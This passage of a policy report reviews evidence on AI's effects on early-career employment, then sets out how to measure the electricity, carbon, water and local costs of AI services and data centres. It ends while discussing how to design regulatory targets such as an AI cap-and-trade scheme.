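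Over-hiring doesn't explain the timing of the fall well. Compared with the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The fall had erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and a simple correction should have stopped there. The results also barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and changed only slightly when they left out technology firms.

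The researchers measured how people use AI with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by work task and by whether users hand over the task or work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation by which handing over was more common. Working with the model was not associated with such a fall, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why the effect of interest rates would depend on how people use a chatbot.

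Usage data cover only one company's users, and a question about a tenancy contract may come from a lawyer, a student or a tenant. Conversations also don't show whether an employer later decided not to hire someone. Neither exposure scores nor usage data can show what the labour market would have been like without AI, or which provider's product caused a particular person to lose a job.

The biggest doubt about the ADP figures is whether they represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Other government records show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the direction is probably right, but the national shortfall could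 be well below 19 per cent.

### Danish workplaces

If AI is replacing junior staff, their numbers should fall first at the workplaces that use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not.

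The study found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

Early-career employment declined in Denmark, as it did in the American records, but Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut junior jobs no more than others did. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American decline to AI.

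The comparison isn't conclusive, because it cancels out any effect that AI has on both kinds of workplace. Suppose adopters cut junior staff from 100 to 92 because chatbots do the work, while other firms make the same cut because they expect to buy chatbots soon or are losing customers to the adopters. The estimated effect would then be zero. About 40 per cent of workers at the comparison workplaces had also used chatbots at work, without any encouragement, tools or training from their employer. But the figure was 93 per cent at workplaces that offered all three, and it would be surprising if such a large difference in use had no visible effect on hiring. A better objection is that the evidence dates from 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text, and software that carries out long tasks unaided was not yet in wide use.

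### Counts for whole economies and sectors

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studied how the mix of occupations across the American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In an article for Brookings, they reported that the share of people in the occupations most vulnerable to AI was broadly stable. That share should have fallen if AI were automating jobs on a large scale.

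This is compatible with the ADP results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups, where employment fell by 11 per cent. The decline therefore comes to at most

10% × 57% × 11% ≈ 0.6% of all jobs.

A measure of the whole workforce would hardly register it, however much it matters to the people concerned.

Unemployment figures can also fail to show it. Another Brookings article describes Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, which classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. The same article reports that advertised vacancies fell more in exposed occupations, but that this decline started in 2022, which again suggests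 that interest rates were a cause.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US used a simpler baseline, the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two organisations found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million predicted by extending the trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations concluded that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

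The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs is sensitive to the trend line. The missing jobs amount to 4.5 per cent of the predicted total, so the gap disappears if growth after 2019 would have been about 0.65 percentage points a year slower anyway. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has interests on both sides of the question. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it raises money to retrain workers and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

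Effects are easier to detect in a single vulnerable occupation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed a year-on-year fall in employment. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other white-collar employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the rest continued to grow. Interest rates alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since they would probably have affected both.

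The Philippines appears to be an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. The figure covers other office services as well as call centres, so the two trends may not conflict. AI may also be moving work there. Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggest that companies can hire abroad more easily when AI bridges language differences, and note that an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If so, a researcher who used Philippine workers as the comparison group for American ones would overstate the damage.

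AI could also reduce pay without changing the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment company Apollo, used the Claude data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 where AI use was high, and no detectable effect on employment. The employment result fits the ADP records, which also show little change for all ages combined, but the pay result conflicts with them. The decline was by far the largest among service workers, at 24.3 per cent. Their pay rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, so the measured decline may reflect the end of a labour shortage rather than AI.

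### Why the results differ

| Study | Place and end of data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States, June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab | United States, mid-2025 | Mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT | Broad stability |
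| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | United States, 2026 | White-collar jobs and their earlier trend | 1.5 million missing |
| Revelio Labs | World, 2026 | Call centre jobs and their peak | 5.3% fall |

Most of the disagreement comes from method. The Yale researchers looked at all workers and the ADP researchers at a small group, and both found little change in the workforce as a whole. The ADP sample and the government survey also differ because of method, since both cover the same country and years.

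Differences between Denmark and the United States explain less of the contrast in findings than one might expect, because young Danes in exposed jobs also lost ground. The main difference is that one study compares occupations and the other compares workplaces. Timing may explain some of the rest, because the American gap kept widening for 18 months after the Danish records ended. Country matters most for call centres, where the decline began in rich countries.

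Based on these studies, large job losses across the economy up to mid-2026 are very unlikely. Entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI has likely declined, at least in the United States. AI is probably one cause, but nobody has established how much of the decline it accounts for.

### Limits and reporting rules

A target that limits displacement would not work, because whether it had been broken would depend on how the data were adjusted. Suppose employment of young workers in exposed jobs must not fall more than 10 points behind the comparison group. In the ADP results, the unadjusted gap is 17.9 points, with a 95 per cent range of about 11 to 25, so the limit has been broken. With all three adjustments, the range runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3, which is too wide to tell whether the limit has been broken. The target would lead to years of legal disputes over whether to adjust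 for education.

It is also unclear who would have to comply. A provider doesn't hire or dismiss its customers' staff, and an employer that uses three companies' models couldn't tell which one replaced a trainee. A limit on layoffs alone would be easier to check, but employers could meet it by not hiring new staff instead.

Advance notice and reporting requirements are much less demanding. The federal WARN Act of 1988 already requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but it doesn't require them to mention AI. In March 2025, New York added a question to its own notice form asking whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Reportedly, no company ticked the box in roughly the first year.

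Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a broader rule in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Some people who expect AI to be good for workers also support better tracking. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* argues that any effect on net employment so far is probably positive, but recommends that the Department of Labor improve its tracking.

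Asking about unfilled vacancies is clearly better than counting layoffs. If 150 of a company's 1,000 employees leave during the year and it hires only 50 replacements, it shrinks by a tenth without laying anyone off. But the bill still relies on employers to state their reasons, and they have motives to mislead. They can blame AI for a layoff to impress investors, or blame the economy to avoid bad publicity.

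A better rule would require large employers to report hires and departures by occupation and age group, but not the reasons for them. Payroll companies already hold most of this information, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes current trends of this kind from ADP data. The rule would still miss small firms and freelancers, whose clients don't have to give notice when they stop offering work. Hazra and colleagues cite a study of online freelance work in which weekly posts for jobs prone to automation, such as writing and coding, fell by 21 per cent relative to manual jobs after ChatGPT's launch.

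### Productivity and support for those who lose

Many economists would accept displacement as a consequence of higher productivity, because customers gain from lower prices, as the translator's client did, and displaced workers can move to new jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

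But the people who lose their jobs are often not the ones who get the new jobs. By the same forecast, about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of the market, while about 60 per cent of the growth is in the better-paid two-fifths. Former call centre workers in middle-income countries already face this problem. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 per cent of those who moved got higher-paid jobs in technical support, software or similar fields. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

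If the gains from automation exceed the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but they seldom do. RAISE US, one of the larger private efforts, has more than $500 million for education and training, or about $45 for each of the 11 million. The productivity argument is therefore a good reason to reject a limit on displacement, but it also strengthens the case for a minimum level of support.

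Wage insurance is one form of support. A worker who earned $4,000 a month and now earns $3,000 might receive half the difference, $500, for two years. The indicator would be the share of former earnings that displaced workers have recovered, in this case 87.5 per cent. Such support should not depend on proof that AI caused the job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost work to foreign competition, officials had to establish that trade had contributed to the layoff. That would be much harder with AI, since there are no imports to cite as evidence.

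Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have never had a job. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report his proposal to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The proposal would help people who were never hired, and plentiful jobs would give everyone more bargaining power. It would suit a 23-year-old better than a 55-year-old accountant who has a mortgage and doesn't want to become a carer.

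The employment gap is too uncertain to use as a limit, but it could still trigger such help. For example, a government might fund training places and hiring subsidies for young people once their shortfall in exposed jobs had stayed above 10 per cent for a year in both payroll records and an official survey. The ADP payroll figures would already meet that condition, but the 2.2-point gap in the government survey up to 2024 would not. The government should therefore first pay for a survey large enough to show which of the two is right.

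## Measuring energy, carbon, water and local costs

Electricity is much easier to measure than lost work because every data centre has a meter. But the meter doesn't show how much power went into a particular answer, and it doesn't cover the manufacture of the chips or the fuel burned at the power station. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compared published estimates and found that figures for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because researchers count different parts of the system and different kinds of answer. Figures per answer also can't show the costs that fall mainly on people who live near a data centre.

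### What belongs to one answer

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) sets out the usual calculation of energy use, which multiplies the power a computer draws by its running time and by a factor for the building. This factor is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A server that draws 1,000 watts for two hours in a building with a factor of 1.1 uses 2.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

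A model's measured footprint depends on what the researcher counts. The narrowest measure covers only the chips that run the model. Wider measures add the rest of the server, including its own processors and memory, the spare machines that providers keep switched on in case demand jumps, and the building's cooling and power conversion. The widest also include the power station, the manufacture of the hardware, and the training that produced the model.

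Google has measured more of these layers than any other large provider. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant, including those that run the small models for sorting and routing prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half. It consumed 0.26 millilitres of water and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent, which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

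| Layer | Google's figure for the median prompt |
|---|---|
| Chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Rest of the server | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle capacity | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |
| Power generation | 0.023 g of CO2 equivalent, after credit for clean power purchases |
| Manufacture, with some direct emissions | 0.010 g of CO2 equivalent |
| Training | Not counted |

The researchers got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Google could therefore have published a figure less than half of its actual one without measuring anything incorrectly.

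Even the fuller figure omits the network outside Google's data centres and the user's device. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre, at 1.15 litres per kWh, but not the water that power stations consume. An earlier estimate for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, included both and came to 10 to 50 millilitres per answer. GPT-3 was older and less efficient, so the inclusion of power-station water explains only part of the difference.

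Training is the hardest layer to assign to a single answer, because it happens once and the model may then answer any number of prompts. Suppose training takes 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 50 million kWh, and the model answers a billion prompts a day. If the provider replaces it after a year, training adds

50 billion Wh ÷ 365 billion prompts ≈ 0.14 Wh per prompt.

If the provider replaces it after three months, the addition is about 0.55 Wh, more than twice the energy used to answer. Experiments and failed runs add more. Llopis-Garcia (2026) calculated in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that including all of a model's development, not just the final training runs, would make emissions per unit of text 1.5 to 2.9 times as high.

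The French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model in 2025, made with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. The study estimated that an answer of about 300 words emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water, about 38 and 170 times Google's figures. Llopis-Garcia notes that Mistral's figure per answer also excludes training, so training can't explain the gap. Some of the difference in carbon may come from the credit Google takes for clean power. But Mistral didn't publish the energy used per answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest comes from less efficient computers and how much from counting more sources of emissions and water use.

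### Chat, video and agents

Bahi tried to make such figures comparable. The TokWatt database contains 134 estimates from 13 sources, and he recorded whether each one covers the chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, the data center building, and manufacturing. He then converted the estimates to a common boundary that includes the server and the building but not idle machines or manufacturing. He multiplied estimates that cover only the chips by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its chips-only figure.

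He tested the conversion on Google's numbers. It turned the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh into 0.17 Wh, short of Google's full figure of 0.24 Wh, because the narrow figure came from unusually busy machines. The conversion can correct for equipment left out of a measurement but not for how heavily the equipment is used, so it probably makes laboratory measurements look too low.

The evidence on how much energy an ordinary chat answer uses is now fairly good. Five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or a typical large service fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Google measured its figure, OpenAI's chief executive stated one without explaining it, and three other groups calculated theirs from what they knew about the hardware. Other uses need far more energy, and the estimates for them are much less certain.

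| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length first | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. It uses so much energy because it rereads a growing record of its work at each step. The agent figures come from the logs of two people, who estimated the energy from the amount of text processed. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the energy needed to reread text the system has already stored. One of them put this at anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy needed to read the text for the first time. No provider has published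 a measurement.

Agents also make a median misleading. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few demanding prompts can pull up the average, which is reasonable for describing a typical prompt. But suppose 99 per cent of requests are chats that use 0.24 Wh and 1 per cent are agent tasks that use 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, while the average is

0.99 × 0.24 + 0.01 × 150 ≈ 1.74 Wh.

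Anyone who multiplied the median by the number of requests would miss six-sevenths of the electricity.

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI services would generate about 7.2 billion videos in 2026, using 724 GWh of electricity and emitting 124,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The researchers recorded every public video on OpenAI's Sora for 54 days and followed a public counter on another service, HeyGen, for 90. These two services produced about 133 million videos a year, but figures published by six other providers added up to 6.2 billion. The estimate covers services that make whole clips from a written prompt, and leaves out editing tools and the electricity people use to watch the results.

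Estimates for video also depend on what is counted. Coignion and colleagues estimate that the chips use about 24 Wh per video, and that idle machines, the building, training and storage bring the total to about 100 Wh. Counting only what Bahi counts would give roughly 40 Wh, a third of his own value for a short video. His value comes from open models that researchers ran themselves, while Coignion and colleagues assumed that commercial services are considerably more efficient.

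The number of videos is also uncertain, because more than half of the 6.2 billion come from a single service, Grok Imagine, and providers choose what to disclose and over what period. AI makes about 20 million videos a day, so a billion daily chat prompts would outnumber them 50 to 1. Yet the videos use about 480 GWh a year, excluding training, which is over five times as much as the prompts would use.

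### Why the total is so much larger

At Google's median, a billion prompts a day use

1 billion × 0.24 Wh × 365 ≈ 88 GWh a year.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks energy use, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485,000 GWh, in 2025. The prompts would account for about 0.02 per cent of that, and ten times as many would still account for only 0.2 per cent.

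Most of the rest isn't generative AI. As Llopis-Garcia reports, the IEA expects data centres built mainly for AI to more than triple their consumption by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That means they used less than about 155 TWh in 2025, under a third of the total. The other data centres mostly store files, stream video and run websites and company software, although some also run AI.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the AI part, which includes training, agents, images, video and older kinds of AI, such as systems that choose advertisements. A provider that reports only the energy of a typical prompt leaves all of these out. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that answering users may account for more than 90 per cent of the computing for language models. For video, Coignion and colleagues attribute a third of the electricity to training, but they had to guess how often companies retrain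 their models.

The IEA's central projection is that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres would account for roughly two-thirds of the growth. The IEA expects the energy used per task to keep falling, but more people are using AI, and they are using it for more demanding tasks. If AI text queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, so chat alone can't explain the projection.

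Electricity use could easily differ from the projected 950 TWh. Reaching that level would take growth of about 14 per cent a year, less than the 17 per cent recorded in 2025, when AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make much faster growth less likely before 2030, but that it could happen afterwards.

Its November 2026 outlook is about 5 per cent higher, a small difference for a forecast of this kind. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) reports a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 if governments follow their stated policies. A Chinese news report on the same outlook, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), puts the combined demand of fewer than 100 large AI projects at 50 gigawatts (GW), about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running at full power all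 year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all data centres used in 2025. A list of planned projects is a poor forecast of consumption, though, because not all of them will be built and data centres rarely run at full power all the time.

Agents could change these totals more than anything else. Bahi calculates that a billion people each using 24 Wh a day would require an average of 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Twenty chat answers a day per person would require less than a third of that. Adding ten agent tasks a day per person would raise the total to 63 GW, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. He presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and the agent estimates are weak. But they would have to be more than 200 times too high for the ten agent tasks to use less energy than the twenty chat answers.

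### When efficiency doesn't reduce the total

Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and most of the rest to keeping machines busier. If use grew 50-fold over the same period, total energy would still rise by half:

50 ÷ 33 ≈ 1.5.

The same problem of rate and total arose with airline safety, and growth on this scale is plausible. Coignion and colleagues cite Google's report that its AI products processed 9.7 trillion units of text a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many.

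A rebound is the extra use that efficiency itself causes by making a product cheaper or faster, though people often apply the term to any such increase. If use would have grown 20-fold without the efficiency gain, total energy would have risen to 20 times its starting level, and the gain held it to 1.5 times. If use would not have grown, the gain raised the total by half. The provider's meter shows the same increase in both cases. A target for total energy therefore does not require an estimate of rebound, while any claim that efficiency "saved" a certain amount depends on a guess about what people would have done otherwise.

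Efficiency gains also enable better products, which use more energy. In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, the number of AI videos grows about 13-fold by 2030, but electricity use grows 74-fold, to about 54 TWh. Longer and sharper videos raise the chips' energy use per video from 24 to 214 Wh, despite improved hardware and software. If the number, length and resolution of videos stayed at their 2026 levels, the same technical improvements would cut electricity use by about two-fifths.

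The researchers calculate that emissions in the main scenario would stay flat only if software became 75 per cent more efficient each year, rather than the 10 per cent they assumed. Their assumption may be too pessimistic, given the efficiency Google gained with text in one year. Demand may also grow more slowly than they assumed. OpenAI closed Sora in 2026, and the researchers note that the high cost of video gives providers a reason to limit it. The scenario shows how higher video quality can cancel out efficiency gains, but it is weak evidence about how much electricity AI video will use in 2030.

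### Two ways to count carbon

Once the electricity is known, a provider can calculate its emissions in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted to buy, even if the plant that generates it is far away. In 2024, Google's electricity averaged 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh by location but only 94 grams after its clean power purchases. Elsworth and colleagues used the lower number. With the higher one, the median prompt would emit

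0.24 × 345 ÷ 1,000 + 0.010 ≈ 0.09 grams,

nearly three times the published 0.03.

The two methods can diverge much further on a grid that runs on fossil fuels. Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh a year from a grid that emits 600 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 600,000 tonnes. The company then contracts for 0.9 TWh from a wind farm in another region and reports market-based emissions of 60,000 tonnes, although the power stations near the data centre burn as much coal and gas as before.

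Market-based accounting is justified partly because it rewards companies that pay for clean power. If the contract leads a developer to build a wind farm that replaces equally dirty power elsewhere, global emissions fall by 540,000 tonnes, and the reported figure fairly reflects the effect on the climate. If the wind farm already existed and would have sold its power anyway, the contract does not reduce emissions, but the market-based figure is still 60,000 tonnes. Annual totals also let a company count solar power generated at noon against electricity that its data centre used at midnight.

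Location-based accounting has the opposite weakness, since it gives a company no credit for getting a new wind farm built. It also uses the grid's average emissions, although the extra power for a new data centre may come from a gas or coal plant that is dirtier than average. According to 金融界, the IEA expects data centres' emissions to grow by 70 per cent by 2030, mostly from gas and coal plants, even though technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of clean power. Neither method is sufficient alone, so a provider should report both and state how much of its contracted power comes from plants built because of the contract.

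Trends also differ between the two methods. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based emissions per kWh fell by 30 per cent, while its location-based emissions fell by 6 per cent. If a target required a 25 per cent reduction without naming the method, a provider with these figures could meet it by reporting market-based emissions.

How a company reports emissions also depends on who owns the equipment. Kim and colleagues explain that companies report emissions from fuel they burn themselves as Scope 1, from purchased electricity as Scope 2, and from elsewhere in their supply chain, including rented cloud computers, as Scope 3. A provider could reduce its Scope 2 emissions by moving its model from its own data centre to a rented one, even if total emissions stayed the same, so a target needs to cover all three scopes.

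### Household bills

Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh of electricity consumed worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). This global share is a poor measure of whether they harm their neighbours, because a higher electricity bill affects only the customers of a particular grid, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

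Whether a data centre raises prices depends mainly on how much spare capacity the grid has. Much of the cost of electricity is fixed, because power lines and plants cost almost the same however much people use them. The IEA compares this to an airline that can lower its fares on a route with full planes. Before a data centre arrives, the grid in the example below has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, all at one price. The last column shows what a household using 10,000 kWh a year pays towards the fixed costs.

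| What happens | Fixed costs | Sales | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | $1,000 |
| It uses 2 TWh of spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | $833 |
| The grid spends another $400 million a year to supply 2 TWh | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | $1,167 |
| The grid spends the $400 million but the data centre uses only 1 TWh | $1.4 billion | 11 TWh | $1,273 |

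The last case is a realistic danger. The IEA notes that data centres often ask for larger connections than they need at first and then add servers gradually. Households could avoid the increase if the data centre paid for the new equipment, which regulators can require through the tariffs it pays.

The evidence on actual bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor reran the 2025/26 auction without data centres' demand and found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost. But PJM had also changed its auction rules, and older plants were closing, so people still disagree about how much of the increase data centres caused. Without those other changes, data centres' demand would probably have added less to the cost.

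Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that retail prices had generally risen less in states where electricity demand grew faster. They attributed price increases more to other causes, such as the cost of replacing old power lines and recovering from storms and wildfires. The two findings are compatible because the Berkeley data end in 2024, before the expensive PJM auction affected bills, and many grids had spare capacity in the years they cover. Data centres may also choose states where power is already cheap, which would make them appear to keep prices down.

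Much of the $9.3 billion is also a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power plants, because the PJM auction pays those plants the same price as new ones. Voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 had no reason to care about this distinction, but a limit on price rises would count such transfers as waste. It would also penalise data centres for changes in the price of gas.

### Water and air near the data centre

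Water use looks negligible per prompt and can still be a problem for one town. At 0.26 millilitres each, a billion prompts a day consume 260,000 litres, about a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool, spread over many data centres. But take a single large site whose computers draw 100 megawatts. At Google's average rate, it consumes

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.15 litres ≈ 2.8 million litres a day.

That is as much as about 9,000 people use at home, if each uses 300 litres a day. It would be noticeable in a town that rations water in summer, but perhaps not in one beside a large river. Coignion and colleagues cite a finding that nearly two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in regions under high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. Water use by these data centres could therefore do harm, but the finding does not include how much they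 use.

The meaning of a water figure also depends on whether it counts water withdrawn or water consumed. Google returns about a fifth of the water it takes and consumes the rest, mostly through evaporation. Consumption better measures how much water a town loses over a year, but withdrawal matters more when the supply is short on a particular day, because returned water may come back later, warmer or further downstream.

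A provider can nearly eliminate cooling water by using air instead, as Google plans to do at new sites in dry areas. But air cooling usually takes more electricity. Suppose it adds 10 megawatts of demand at the site above, and the power station consumes 1 litre of water per kWh. The town saves 2.8 million litres a day, while the power station uses another 240,000 litres, perhaps in a different river basin. Switching to air is probably worthwhile if the town is dry and the power station isn't. A limit on total water use would also favour the switch, but a limit on electricity alone would discourage it.

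Air pollution is a newer concern, because some developers now build gas-fired plants at their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects these plants to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. About a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building when the agency checked satellite images. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. These gases do the most harm to people downwind, so a turbine beside a dense neighbourhood is much more dangerous than the same turbine in a desert.

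The number of turbines is a poor measure of this harm. Developers have to install 30 to 70 per cent more on-site capacity than the data centre needs to keep the power reliable, and the spare turbines may seldom run. Two sites with the same equipment could therefore emit very different amounts. A regulator needs to know how long each turbine runs, what it emits and how many people live nearby. Carbon accounts don't include this information, and buying wind power from another region doesn't reduce the exhaust that nearby residents breathe.

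### Indicators for a target

A target needs several measures because no single number covers both the global and the local harms. Each measure below covers something that another would miss.

| Indicator | Who reports it | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity for AI in a year, including training and rented computers | Provider | Energy per prompt can fall while the total rises |
| Average energy per completed task, separately for chat, reasoning, images, video and agents | Provider | A total doesn't show which products are wasteful |
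| Carbon by location and by market, including manufacture | Provider | Distant purchases can hide fossil power |
| Water consumed and withdrawn each month, by river basin | Operator of each site | An annual average can hide a dry summer |
| Nitrogen oxides and running hours of on-site turbines | Operator of each site | Carbon accounts don't cover local air |
| Yearly cost of grid equipment built for a data centre and not covered by its payments | Utility | Price rises have many other causes |

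Energy use should be reported per completed task, because providers can define a "prompt" as they like. If an agent uses 150 Wh on a task and the provider counts each of its 100 calls to the model as a prompt, the reported figure is 1.5 Wh. The figure should also be an average that includes the energy used by idle machines and the building. Providers have to measure it themselves, since outside estimates are too uncertain for enforcing a target. Bahi warns against using TokWatt, a source of such estimates, for regulatory reporting, and 12 of TokWatt's 19 typical values rest on a single source.

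Providers should break down the carbon figures by grid, since some grids already have a carbon price or an emissions cap. Local indicators need a baseline from before the data centre opens, because nobody can collect one afterwards. A year of readings from the nearest wells and air monitors would cost little compared with building the data centre.

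## Choosing the form and the level of the target

After choosing a good indicator, a regulator still has to decide what the target should require. It can limit a harm or prescribe precautions against it, count harm per use or in total, and hold one provider or the whole sector responsible. It can also set a fixed limit or charge for each unit of harm. The best combination differs between false answers, carbon emissions and water use, so one form of target for all the social costs of AI would fit most of them badly.

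### Outcome or procedure

An outcome target limits the harm itself, for example by capping the share of news answers that are false. The provider can choose the cheapest way to comply and switch when a better one appears. A procedural target prescribes conduct, such as testing every new model on recent news before release.

Targets that require procedures suit harms that are hard to measure. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Measuring how much pollutant seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has adopted the required technology. Procedures also suit rare harms. If a product causes an average of one serious fraud a year, more than a third of years will have none by chance, so a year without fraud is weak evidence that the product is safe.

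A provider can follow a procedure and still do harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks but acknowledge that they could check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company that promises outside audits, for example, could choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Companies also break their promises. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

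False answers about the news are common enough to measure, so an outcome target suits them. Prohibited harms need a rule about conduct, because no filter stops every case.

### Rate or total

A rate depends mostly on things the provider controls, and it doesn't penalise a provider for becoming popular. But outsiders bear the total, and a scheme that appears to limit the total may limit only the rate.

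Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose one such scheme. In ordinary cap-and-trade, a government issues a fixed number of allowances to pollute, and companies buy and sell them. Bornstein and Bedi would give AI companies allowances for the power they use to answer customers, according to the formula

A = O × B × C.

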